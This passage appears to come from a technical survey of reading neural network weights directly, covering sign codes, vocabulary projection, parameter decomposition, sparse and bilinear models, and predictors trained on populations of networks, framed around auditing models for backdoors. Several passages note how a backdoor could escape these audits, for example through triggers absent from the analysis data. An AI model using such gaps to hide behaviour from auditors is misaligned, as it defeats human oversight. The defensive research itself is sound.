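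Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked at the signs of weights and mostly ignored their sizes. One of their networks has 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output. They trained it on a formula that is true if both inputs are on in at least one of eight pairs, such as (x₃, x₁₁) or (x₀, x₄).

Training spread each pair over several neurons instead of giving each pair its own. Inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights into neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, which Adler and colleagues call the pair's code. These neurons have negative biases, so one input alone has little effect, but both together activate them. Neuron 4 also belongs to the codes of three other pairs. Inputs x₃ and x₄ are not one of the eight pairs. When both are on, only neurons 0 and 4 in the code of x₃ respond, and a neuron with a negative output weight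 cancels their effect. When the inputs are one of the eight pairs, that neuron's two incoming weights have opposite signs, so it stays nearly inactive.

A short program can recover the formula from the first weight matrix. Each column contains one input's weights. The program takes the absolute values of the weights and pairs each column with the one it correlates with most strongly. Adler and colleagues tried this on ten random formulas for each of several network sizes and amounts of training data. The program recovered the pairs almost perfectly whenever the network had learned the formula well. This is static analysis in the strict sense and uses no reference model, but the analyst has to know that the formula is made of pairs.

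In a harder task, a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons had to detect four consecutive inputs that were on. Adler and colleagues read a code for each possible position from the signs of the weights. Using only these codes, they then tried to locate the runs of four from the hidden activations, and found exactly the right set of positions in 82.6% of cases. For the simpler question of whether an input contained any run, the codes gave false positives on 6.8% of the negative inputs, compared with 0.7% for the network, so the codes capture only part of what the network does.

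The sign patterns also become less distinctive as the hidden layer grows. The researchers' summary for the software company Red Hat describes an experiment with 64 clauses of four inputs each. The main pattern was about twice as common as chance would predict in the smallest networks, but only about 1.7 times as common in the largest, which had 128 hidden neurons. Another pattern was only 1.16 times as common as chance would predict in that network. These results are good statistical evidence that the codes exist, but an individual match could easily be an accident.

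### Larger language models

Elhage and colleagues' tables suggest a way to label the parts of much larger models. Every part of a transformer reads from or writes to the same stream of vectors, so an analyst can compare any weight vector of the right length with the vectors of all the tokens and list the tokens that fit best. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) applied this method to all the weight matrices of a transformer, working mainly with GPT-2 medium.

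The translation is approximate. It leaves out biases and layer normalisation. It should also use an inverse of the embedding matrix for weights that read from the stream, but Dar and colleagues used the transpose because the top few tokens from an exact inverse represented the original vector poorly.

Their most relevant test for auditing compared a fine-tuned model with a reference model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, then projected the differences between its weights and the reference model's into the vocabulary. The projection produced words that express opinions of films. In another test, they used the vocabulary as a common language to transfer a fine-tuned classifier's weights to a model that had only had general training. The resulting classifier reached 70% accuracy on film reviews in 30% of attempts, where guessing gives 50%. Transferring weights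 through the vocabulary evidently preserves some of what they do, but not reliably.

Many neurons give word lists with no obvious theme, so some analysts instead use a weight matrix's singular directions, the directions it stretches most. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, successive directions give lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first direction often gives only the most common tokens, and some heads give nothing recognisable. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the same decomposition to MLP matrices, and *Beyond Components* reports that singular directions within a single head can carry independent computations.

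Two technical problems call for caution. If two singular values are nearly equal, many other pairs of directions fit the matrix almost as well, and tiny rounding differences determine which pair the software returns. The documentation for TransformerLens's *SVDInterpreter*, a tool for this kind of analysis, lists inconsistent results between devices as a known problem. Reading only the directions with the largest singular values, as is usual, may also miss some of what the model learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared language models' weight matrices with random ones and found signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

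A list of words also doesn't show which input leads to which output. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) addressed this by checking the effect table against known pairs, such as France and Paris. A head's score for "country to capital" is the fraction of countries whose capital is among the tokens the head promotes most (the top 10 in most models). Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. They tested 20 relations in six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

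Computing the scores requires no forward passes, but Elhelo and Geva then ran the models to check them. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the correlation between a head's score and its actual output was above 0.7 for most relations, though it was only about 0.45 for linking famous works to their locations. They also switched off the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 at a time in most models. The results for Pythia 12B, an open research model, include:

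| Task | Accuracy of the intact model | Without the heads identified for the task | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Switching off the country-to-capital heads damaged that task but left performance on other tasks unchanged. The damage was less specific for some other relations. For example, removing the heads that form comparatives, such as "faster" from "fast", also cut accuracy on the control tasks from 92% to 63%.

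This method finds only relations that the analyst thought to list. Elhelo and Geva therefore also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the tokens that each head affects most and the outputs that the head promotes for them. GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. GPT-4o found fewer patterns in early layers, which may work with features that no single token expresses.

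Elhelo and Geva's method also leaves out the query–key matrices, so it describes what a head writes when it attends to "France" but not what makes it attend to that word. Heads can also change roles with context. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. Without an account of what triggers a head, an analysis might reveal a backdoor's effect but not the condition that activates it.

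### Why these networks were readable

All these readings start from inputs or outputs that have a known meaning, such as pixels, tokens, numbers or logical variables. Adler and colleagues tested how much this matters by putting a fixed matrix between the logical variables and the first layer, so that each input to the network was a mixture of all the variables. After training, the first layer's weights looked random, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix recovered the codes. Multiplying an attention head's matrices by the embedding works for the same reason.

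The middle layers of a network have no such matrix. Adler and colleagues propose working inwards one layer at a time, using the meanings recovered from each layer to decode the next, but they have no general method for handling the nonlinear functions. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, makes the inner layers even harder to decode.

Most of the fully explained networks were also small, and explaining them still took a long time. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis needed considerable manual effort and that larger models would require automation. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding their one-layer model to understanding a large database, where the algorithm is known but there are far too many entries for anyone to keep in mind. The translation of the Breakout network into Python suggests that language models can take over some of this work,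 but most of that network's weights were zero and it had an underlying program.

Finally, the analysts knew what their networks had learned to do. The Fourier transform was a natural choice for modular addition because remainders are cyclic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other modular operations are harder to analyse because some have no known formula to look for. In the logic networks, the matching columns became easy to see only after Adler and colleagues sorted them by the correct formula. Interpreting even a single table entry can require outside knowledge. One of Elhage and colleagues' models raised the probability of "nes" after "Israel … K", which makes sense only to someone who knows that Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. An auditor looking for a backdoor in a language model knows the model's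 vocabulary but not which behaviour to look for.

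## Attempts to split weight matrices into meaningful parts

Labelling the neurons in the middle of a language model one at a time often fails because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks do this when the features are sparse, meaning each one is absent from most inputs. Features that share neurons then interfere only on the few inputs that contain several of them.

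### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons, which can take negative values, have to store three features. The best arrangement gives the features three directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers A exactly. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network recovers the right two features but at half strength.

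Now suppose the next two neurons store features P, Q and R in the same three directions, and the network needs two connections of strength 1, from A to P and from B to R. Each connection adds the product of its target's direction (as a column) and its source's direction (as a row) to the weight matrix W:

| | Top row of W | Bottom row of W |
|---|---|---|
| A → P | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| B → R | 0.25, −0.43 | 0.43, −0.75 |
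| Total | 1.25, −0.43 | 0.43, −0.75 |

The weight file contains only the total. Its top left entry, 1.25, is the sum of 1 from A → P and 0.25 from B → R, so it doesn't belong to either connection alone.

An analyst who somehow knew all six directions could work out how strongly W connects any two features, by multiplying it by the source's direction on one side and the target's on the other:

| | From A | From B | From C |
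|---|---|---|---|
| To P | 1.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| To Q | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| To R | −1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The network needed only two of these nine connections. The 0.5 from C to Q is a side effect of those two, though it looks like a weaker third connection. W alone doesn't determine which connections the network was designed with, because it has four entries and there are nine possible connections. For example, A, B and C add up to zero, so adding connections of equal strength from all three to Q leaves W unchanged.

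Superposition may be less severe in practice than this example suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks trained to express a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Neurons may therefore be reasonable units for tracing a computation, even if many have no simple meaning.

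### Interference weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term "interference weights" for side effects like the 0.5 from C to Q. These connections affect the output, but they make the network's predictions worse or at least don't improve them.

Olah and colleagues looked for interference weights by training the same toy network twice, with 100 features squeezed into 20 dimensions. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference differed between them. However, an auditor rarely has a second, independently trained copy of a suspect model. Ignoring small weights doesn't work either, because useful and interfering weights overlapped in size in a more realistic toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference is the main obstacle to describing a whole model's circuits,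 but they present the note as preliminary and ask readers to place little confidence in it.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" (as in ACETYLCHOLINE) raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight comes from multiplying the embedding by the output matrix, so even the vocabulary tables used in the case studies can have misleading entries at the top.

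Turner and colleagues measured each weight's average effect on the model's output over about 537 million tokens. For a sample of weights, they also measured whether removing the weight made predictions better or worse. A weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it was useful. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were useful, but the largest from a feature for French word endings connected it to Arabic script. Average effect was a better indicator, and removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased loss by only 0.01.

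The remaining weights were still too many to read. Nearly half of the sampled weights improved predictions at least slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

Both measurements require data because the same weight can be useful or harmful depending on the text. The weight from "IN" to "utions", for example, would be useful in a language where that combination was common. This is a problem for security because a backdoor's trigger may never appear in the analyst's text. The weights behind it would then have no measured effect, and a filter of this kind would discard them along with the interference.

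### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to recover the separate contributions, such as A → P and B → R, from the finished total. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for components, which are vectors of the same length, that meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
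- Any single input needs as few of them as possible to give the original output.
- Each component is simple, with matrices of low rank in few layers.

For example, the matrix that stores A, B and C in two neurons has two rows, one per neuron, and three columns, one per feature. Splitting it by rows or by columns gives parts that add up to the matrix. But an input that contains only B needs both rows and just one column, so the second condition favours the split by columns.

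Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) finds the components by training them. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the top few components and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original network's. Braun and colleagues, who developed APD, tested it on three kinds of toy network whose true parts they knew: one that stores features in superposition, one that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and one that spreads its computation over several layers. APD found the true parts with small errors in all three.

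APD was impractical for larger networks. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only if the analyst correctly guesses how many components a typical input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-length vectors with rank-one matrices, each a single column multiplied by a single row. An auxiliary network predicts how important each matrix is for each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each matrix by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty keeps g low. A matrix with g = 0 must therefore be removable, fully or partly, without changing the output, regardless of how much of the other unimportant matrices is also removed.

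Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be a weaker test, because pieces can cancel. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though each has a large effect. The stochastic method recovered the true parts of the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones on which APD had failed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to transformers and found some interpretable pieces in GPT-2 small, using very few examples.

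In a large model, random removals seldom hit the most damaging combination. A later version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the removals that change the output most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every matrix of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except the embedding and output matrices. The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces for these 24 matrices, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. On average, a token needs 205 of them. Many of the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of input. In one attention layer, for example, a piece of the query matrix and a piece of the key matrix together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions.

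The decomposition is rough. With all the pieces in place, the model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces predicted to matter raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A short search for the most damaging way to remove pieces labelled unimportant changes the output moderately, but a search eight times as long destroys it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't necessarily desirable, but some of these pieces clearly matter in combination.

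A network's true parts may also not add up to its weights. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that stores feature A as a positive value and feature B as a negative one. If the next layer has to double both, a single weight of 2 does both jobs, and there is no sensible way to divide it between them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some of their decompositions, where one piece seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on the sign of its input. According to the discussion of *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would also have trouble separating circuits that a model uses on every token, since no input activates one without the others.

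### Larger models and the need for data

The developers of VPD called parameter decomposition more or less ready for models that people care about, in an announcement narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, got poor results when they tried VPD on single matrices from larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which a given piece of the matrix was active and one on which a different piece was active, then asked it to find the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

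| Source of the matrix | VPD | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues were comparing VPD with their own method, and VPD's developers might have tuned it better. But the gap is wide, and it also appeared when Cao and colleagues edited the weights of Qwen-3-8B. They removed the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. Their pieces did 6.7 times as well as randomly chosen ones, while VPD's did no better than random.

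Cao and colleagues split all 72 matrices in the blocks of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, into simpler pieces. The method ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce what a matrix does to those activations. GPT-2 small appears to be the largest language model that anyone has decomposed across all its blocks. The pieces matched several known steps in a circuit that works out which of two people a sentence refers to, and removing one pair of pieces from the weights suppressed the expected attention pattern.

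None of these methods is static analysis. Cao and colleagues ran each of the three models on 2 billion tokens to decompose one matrix, and they say that weights alone don't determine which of many decompositions a model uses. The pieces they find don't have to add up to the matrix, so weights that matter only for unusual inputs could be missing. VPD accounts for every weight, but it puts whatever the pieces don't capture into a remainder that is treated as unimportant during training. A backdoor that the training text never triggers could end up in that remainder.

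### Bilinear layers

An MLP is hard to analyse from its weights because a nonlinear function sits between its matrices. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied a type of MLP without this function, called a bilinear layer. It multiplies the outputs of two input matrices together, neuron by neuron. Many current models use gated MLPs, and removing the activation function from a gated MLP gives a bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform competitively.

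Every output of such a layer is a sum of products of two inputs. An analyst can therefore collect the relevant weights in a symmetric matrix M and split it into eigenvectors:

output = xᵀMx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector v is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λ determines how much that pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, a neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ gives M the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The formula becomes

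x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The output rises when the two inputs have the same sign and falls when they have opposite signs. Reordering the layer's neurons, or rescaling them without changing the function, doesn't affect M.

This eigenvector decomposition is static analysis in the strict sense and describes the layer exactly. In a digit classifier, each eigenvector of the first layer can be drawn as an image. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that the leading eigenvectors were mostly interpretable, often with different orientations of a digit in their positive and negative parts. Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors account for much of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models.

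The method works only on bilinear layers, so someone has to build the model with them or convert it to use them. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that a language model fine-tuned from SiLU, a common activation function, to bilinear layers reached the expected loss. Depth is a bigger problem, since the number of eigenvectors in the first layer grows as the model's width raised to the number of layers. A four-layer model of width 384 would have about 22 billion eigenvectors in its first layer. Analysing one layer at a time avoids this growth, but in the middle of a language model the eigenvectors are directions in the residual stream, and someone still has to work out what each one represents, as with neurons.

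### Transformers with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations, so features are less likely to share neurons.

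The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes (neurons and similar units) and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second neuron's output.

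Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so this explanation predicts that the model will mistakenly close a long nested list with one bracket. The model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability.

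Gao and colleagues also considered whether an analyst could find these circuits without examples of the task. They are optimistic about the quotation circuit, whose main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. They think the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace this way, because its parts, including some left out of the simplified account, have 1,500 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

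Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but found a flaw in how Gao and colleagues extract them. Drori made up a task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No model learns this from ordinary text, yet the extraction procedure produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The equivalent circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also played different roles in the extracted circuit than in the full model. A small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the full model uses that circuit. The flaw is in the extraction, not in sparse training. The bracket circuit has better support because it predicted mistakes that the full model made.

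Gao and colleagues also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers couldn't keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes going beyond that size as a challenge.

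### Decomposing ordinary weights or training readable ones

The main argument for decomposition is that it works on existing models. Gao and colleagues themselves think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, so a method that required sparse training would leave out the models that matter most. Decomposition also doesn't need the developer's cooperation. An auditor can try it on any downloaded weights, whereas someone hiding a backdoor has no reason to train a model that is easy to read.

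Sparse and bilinear models have definite properties that an analyst can check. A zero weight has no effect on any input, and a bilinear layer's eigenvectors reproduce the layer exactly. Nobody knows the true parts of an ordinary language model, so researchers have to judge a decomposition by indirect signs such as loss, sparsity and whether the pieces seem to make sense. Success on toy networks is encouraging, but researchers built those networks to have clear parts. Trained language models may not have them, and Gao and colleagues concede that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

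Gao and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change for a second task had a weaker effect. Both tests used small four-layer models. Training the bridges also required running the ordinary model throughout, so an auditor would again need text that brings out the behaviour.

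## Experiments on populations of trained networks

Reading a network by hand requires an analyst who can recognise what the weights are doing, but a second model can also learn to do this. Researchers train thousands of networks, record how they trained each one and how well it performs, and then train a predictor to recover one of these facts from the weights alone. This needs no theory of how the networks work, but it needs many examples, so nearly all the work below assumes access to other models with known labels (level 3). Han and colleagues call the field weight space learning.

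### Accuracy from summary statistics

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks, now known as the Small CNN Zoo. They trained 30,000 on each of four sets of greyscale images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. All the networks have the same architecture, with 4,970 weights. The researchers chose each network's training settings at random, including the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the learning rate, the activation function and the share of the training images used.

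For each of the four layers, they calculated the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases. They then trained a standard method based on decision trees to predict test accuracy from these 56 numbers, using half of each collection, and tested it on the other half. They also tried other inputs. The table gives R², which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average.

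| Input to the predictor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 layer statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| 14 statistics of the last layer | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| 7 statistics of the whole network | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Training settings, without weights | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

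For CIFAR-10, an R² of 0.984 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 for guessing the average. The statistics do better than the full weights even though they contain less information, probably because 56 numbers are easier to learn from than 4,970.

The task is easier than these figures suggest. The best CIFAR-10 network is only 56% accurate, and many are close to the 10% expected from guessing, so much of the variation is between networks that learned something and networks that didn't. The two groups can be easy to tell apart. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with two common optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, the largest bias in the last layer is below 0.1 in the networks that failed and above 0.1 in all the others. Biases start at zero in this collection, so a network whose biases have barely moved has probably learned little.

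### Traces of the training settings

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, predicted training settings instead of accuracy. They trained 16,000 image classifiers with roughly 20,000 to 390,000 weights each and left out those that failed to learn. For networks with a fixed architecture of 92,868 weights, their predictor identified the training dataset, optimiser, activation function and method of setting the initial weights with fairly high accuracy. It could not do this for the batch size, the number of examples per update.

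The dataset, optimiser and activation function leave traces in different parts of a network. Eilertsen and colleagues found the best evidence of the dataset in the first layer, in how sharply neighbouring weights in a filter differ, which is related to the edges in the training images. They found evidence of the optimiser mostly in the biases of the convolutional layers. They could also infer the activation function, which a weight file doesn't record, mainly from the running averages that some layers keep of their inputs. They could predict many of the settings from just 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network.

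The task gets harder as the number of possible answers grows. *MLDS* (2021) classified networks by which of several automata, or simple abstract machines, had generated their training data. With five automata, the best classifiers were right 99% to 100% of the time. With 100 automata, the best one was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Each of these predictors learns one label. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) first trained an encoder without labels. The encoder compresses a network's weights into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the weights from the code. The encoder also learns to give similar codes to altered copies of the same network, such as copies with reordered neurons, and different codes to different networks. A linear formula then predicts each property from the code.

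This predicted test accuracy on the Small CNN Zoo with an R² of 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for a linear formula based on layer statistics. (Unterthiner and colleagues got higher figures from the same statistics, but with decision trees and on data that didn't include networks from every stage of training.) R² was lower for the learning rate (0.37 to 0.49) and for the generalisation gap (0.27 to 0.49), which is the difference between training and test accuracy.

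An encoder of this type accepts only one architecture. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (2024) avoids this restriction by cutting the weights into pieces and encoding short sequences of those pieces. *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025) adapts the method to the varied models on Hugging Face, which were trained for other purposes.

*WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis et al., 2026) also encodes samples of each network's training data. Its training pulls the code for a network's weights towards the code for that network's dataset and away from the codes for other datasets. A few examples from a new dataset are then enough to look up the networks trained on the most similar data. Asefaw and colleagues mainly use this to generate weights for new tasks, but an auditor with sample data and a labelled collection of networks could in principle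 use it to compare a suspect model with candidate datasets.

### Predictors that ignore the order of neurons

Layer statistics don't change when neurons are reordered, but they don't record which neurons a weight connects. A predictor that reads the raw weights has this information, but must learn that reordering neurons doesn't change what the network computes. One solution is to add reordered copies of each network to the training data. In the experiment described above, where a predictor had to recognise which image class a network had learned, Atkinson used up to 400 copies per network. This raised the predictor's rate of including the correct class in its top ten guesses from 47% to 86%.

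The other solution is to build the symmetry into the predictor. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) and *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describe predictors made of equivariant layers, which take a network's weights and return new arrays of the same shape. Reordering the network's neurons reorders the values in a layer's output correspondingly, but doesn't change them.

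For a network with two weight matrices and no biases, the layer designed by Zhou and colleagues replaces the entry in row j, column k of W₁ with

a₁ · (sum of W₁) + a₂ · (sum of W₂) + b · (sum of column k of W₁) + c · (sum of row j of W₁) + e · (sum of column j of W₂) + d · (the entry itself)

Row j of W₁ and column j of W₂ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden neuron j, so the formula combines each weight with totals for the neurons it connects. Training sets the coefficients a₁ to e. If they are all 1, the two-neuron network from the discussion of symmetries gives:

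| | Rows of W₁ | W₂ | Rows of the output for W₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, −1) | 2, −1 | (16, 14), (14, 7) |
| Neurons swapped | (3, −1), (1, 2) | −1, 2 | (14, 7), (16, 14) |

The first entry, for example, is 5 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16. Swapping the neurons swaps the rows of the output and changes nothing else. A predictor stacks several of these layers with nonlinear functions between them, then sums over all the neurons, so the result doesn't depend on their order.

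For the three matrices of the digit network, this kind of layer has 22 coefficients, while an unrestricted linear layer would have about 700 million. The formula also treats the input pixels as interchangeable, which they are not. Zhou and colleagues correct this by adding position labels to the first and last matrices, or by using a larger version of the layer that treats only the hidden neurons as interchangeable.

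Two 2024 papers, by Kofinas et al. and Lim et al., instead represent a trained network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges. The graph networks that process these graphs are designed so that the order of the nodes doesn't matter. According to Atkinson, graph networks need less redesign for each new architecture but tend to be slow and use a lot of memory.

Zhou and colleagues tested their predictor on the Small CNN Zoo using Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. For CIFAR-10, τ was 0.934, only slightly better than the 0.915 they got from layer statistics. For SVHN, it was 0.931 compared with 0.843, so the predictor ranked about 97% of pairs correctly instead of 92%.

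These layers account for reordering but not for rescaling, which Navon and colleagues leave to future work. Two ReLU networks that compute the same function can therefore still get different predictions.

Navon and colleagues also proved that their kind of predictor can approximate a forward pass of the network it reads. Such a predictor could therefore base its answer on what the network does, though training may well produce one that uses an easier method. If it did learn to carry out forward passes, it would no longer be doing static analysis, for the same reason as the language model trained by Kabra and colleagues.

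### Probing with learned vectors

Another way around the symmetries is to look at a network's outputs, because the symmetries don't affect them. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this general type. The first, by Kahana and colleagues (2025), trains a set of artificial inputs together with a classifier. The analyst feeds the inputs to the whole suspect network and gives its outputs to the classifier. The method needs no real data, and researchers usually group it with learning from weights, but it is dynamic analysis and requires level 5 access because it runs the suspect network.

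In the second method, by Horwitz and colleagues (2025), the analyst multiplies a single weight matrix by learned vectors. In the two-neuron network, multiplying W₁ by (1, 1) gives 3 and 2, the sums of its rows. Other vectors give weighted sums of each row's entries. This resembles the first step in running a layer, but the vectors needn't resemble the layer's real inputs, and the analyst doesn't apply the nonlinear function or pass the result to the next layer. It is therefore reasonable to count the method as static analysis.

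Unlike the first method, single-layer probing is sensitive to the order of neurons. It works best within what Horwitz and colleagues call a model tree, a group of models fine-tuned from the same base, because fine-tuning mostly leaves neurons in place. Over 70% of the Hugging Face models that name their base model belong to trees with at least 100 members.

### Weights relative to a reference

All the models in a tree start from the same weights, so they differ only in how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved them. Shin and colleagues therefore subtract a reference matrix before probing, an approach they call displacement probing. They tested it on four families of image models, predicting which classes of images each model's fine-tuning data had contained. Three of the families are vision transformers of a standard size, ViT-B, with about 86 million parameters, but the method reads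 only one layer. This table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| What the probe reads | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Weights minus a random matrix | 91.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Weights minus the base model's | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Weights minus the tree's average | 95.4 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
| Weights minus a learned reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

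Layer statistics like those used by Unterthiner and colleagues gave 66% accuracy for ResNet and 51% to 52% for the others, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Subtraction seems to help by making the relevant differences easier to learn. It adds no information, since every model in a tree has the same matrix subtracted. For a linear probe, it only shifts the results by a constant, which the predictor could learn for itself. Shin and colleagues tested this by giving the predictor an adjustable constant that started at zero, but on ResNet this recovered none of the improvement.

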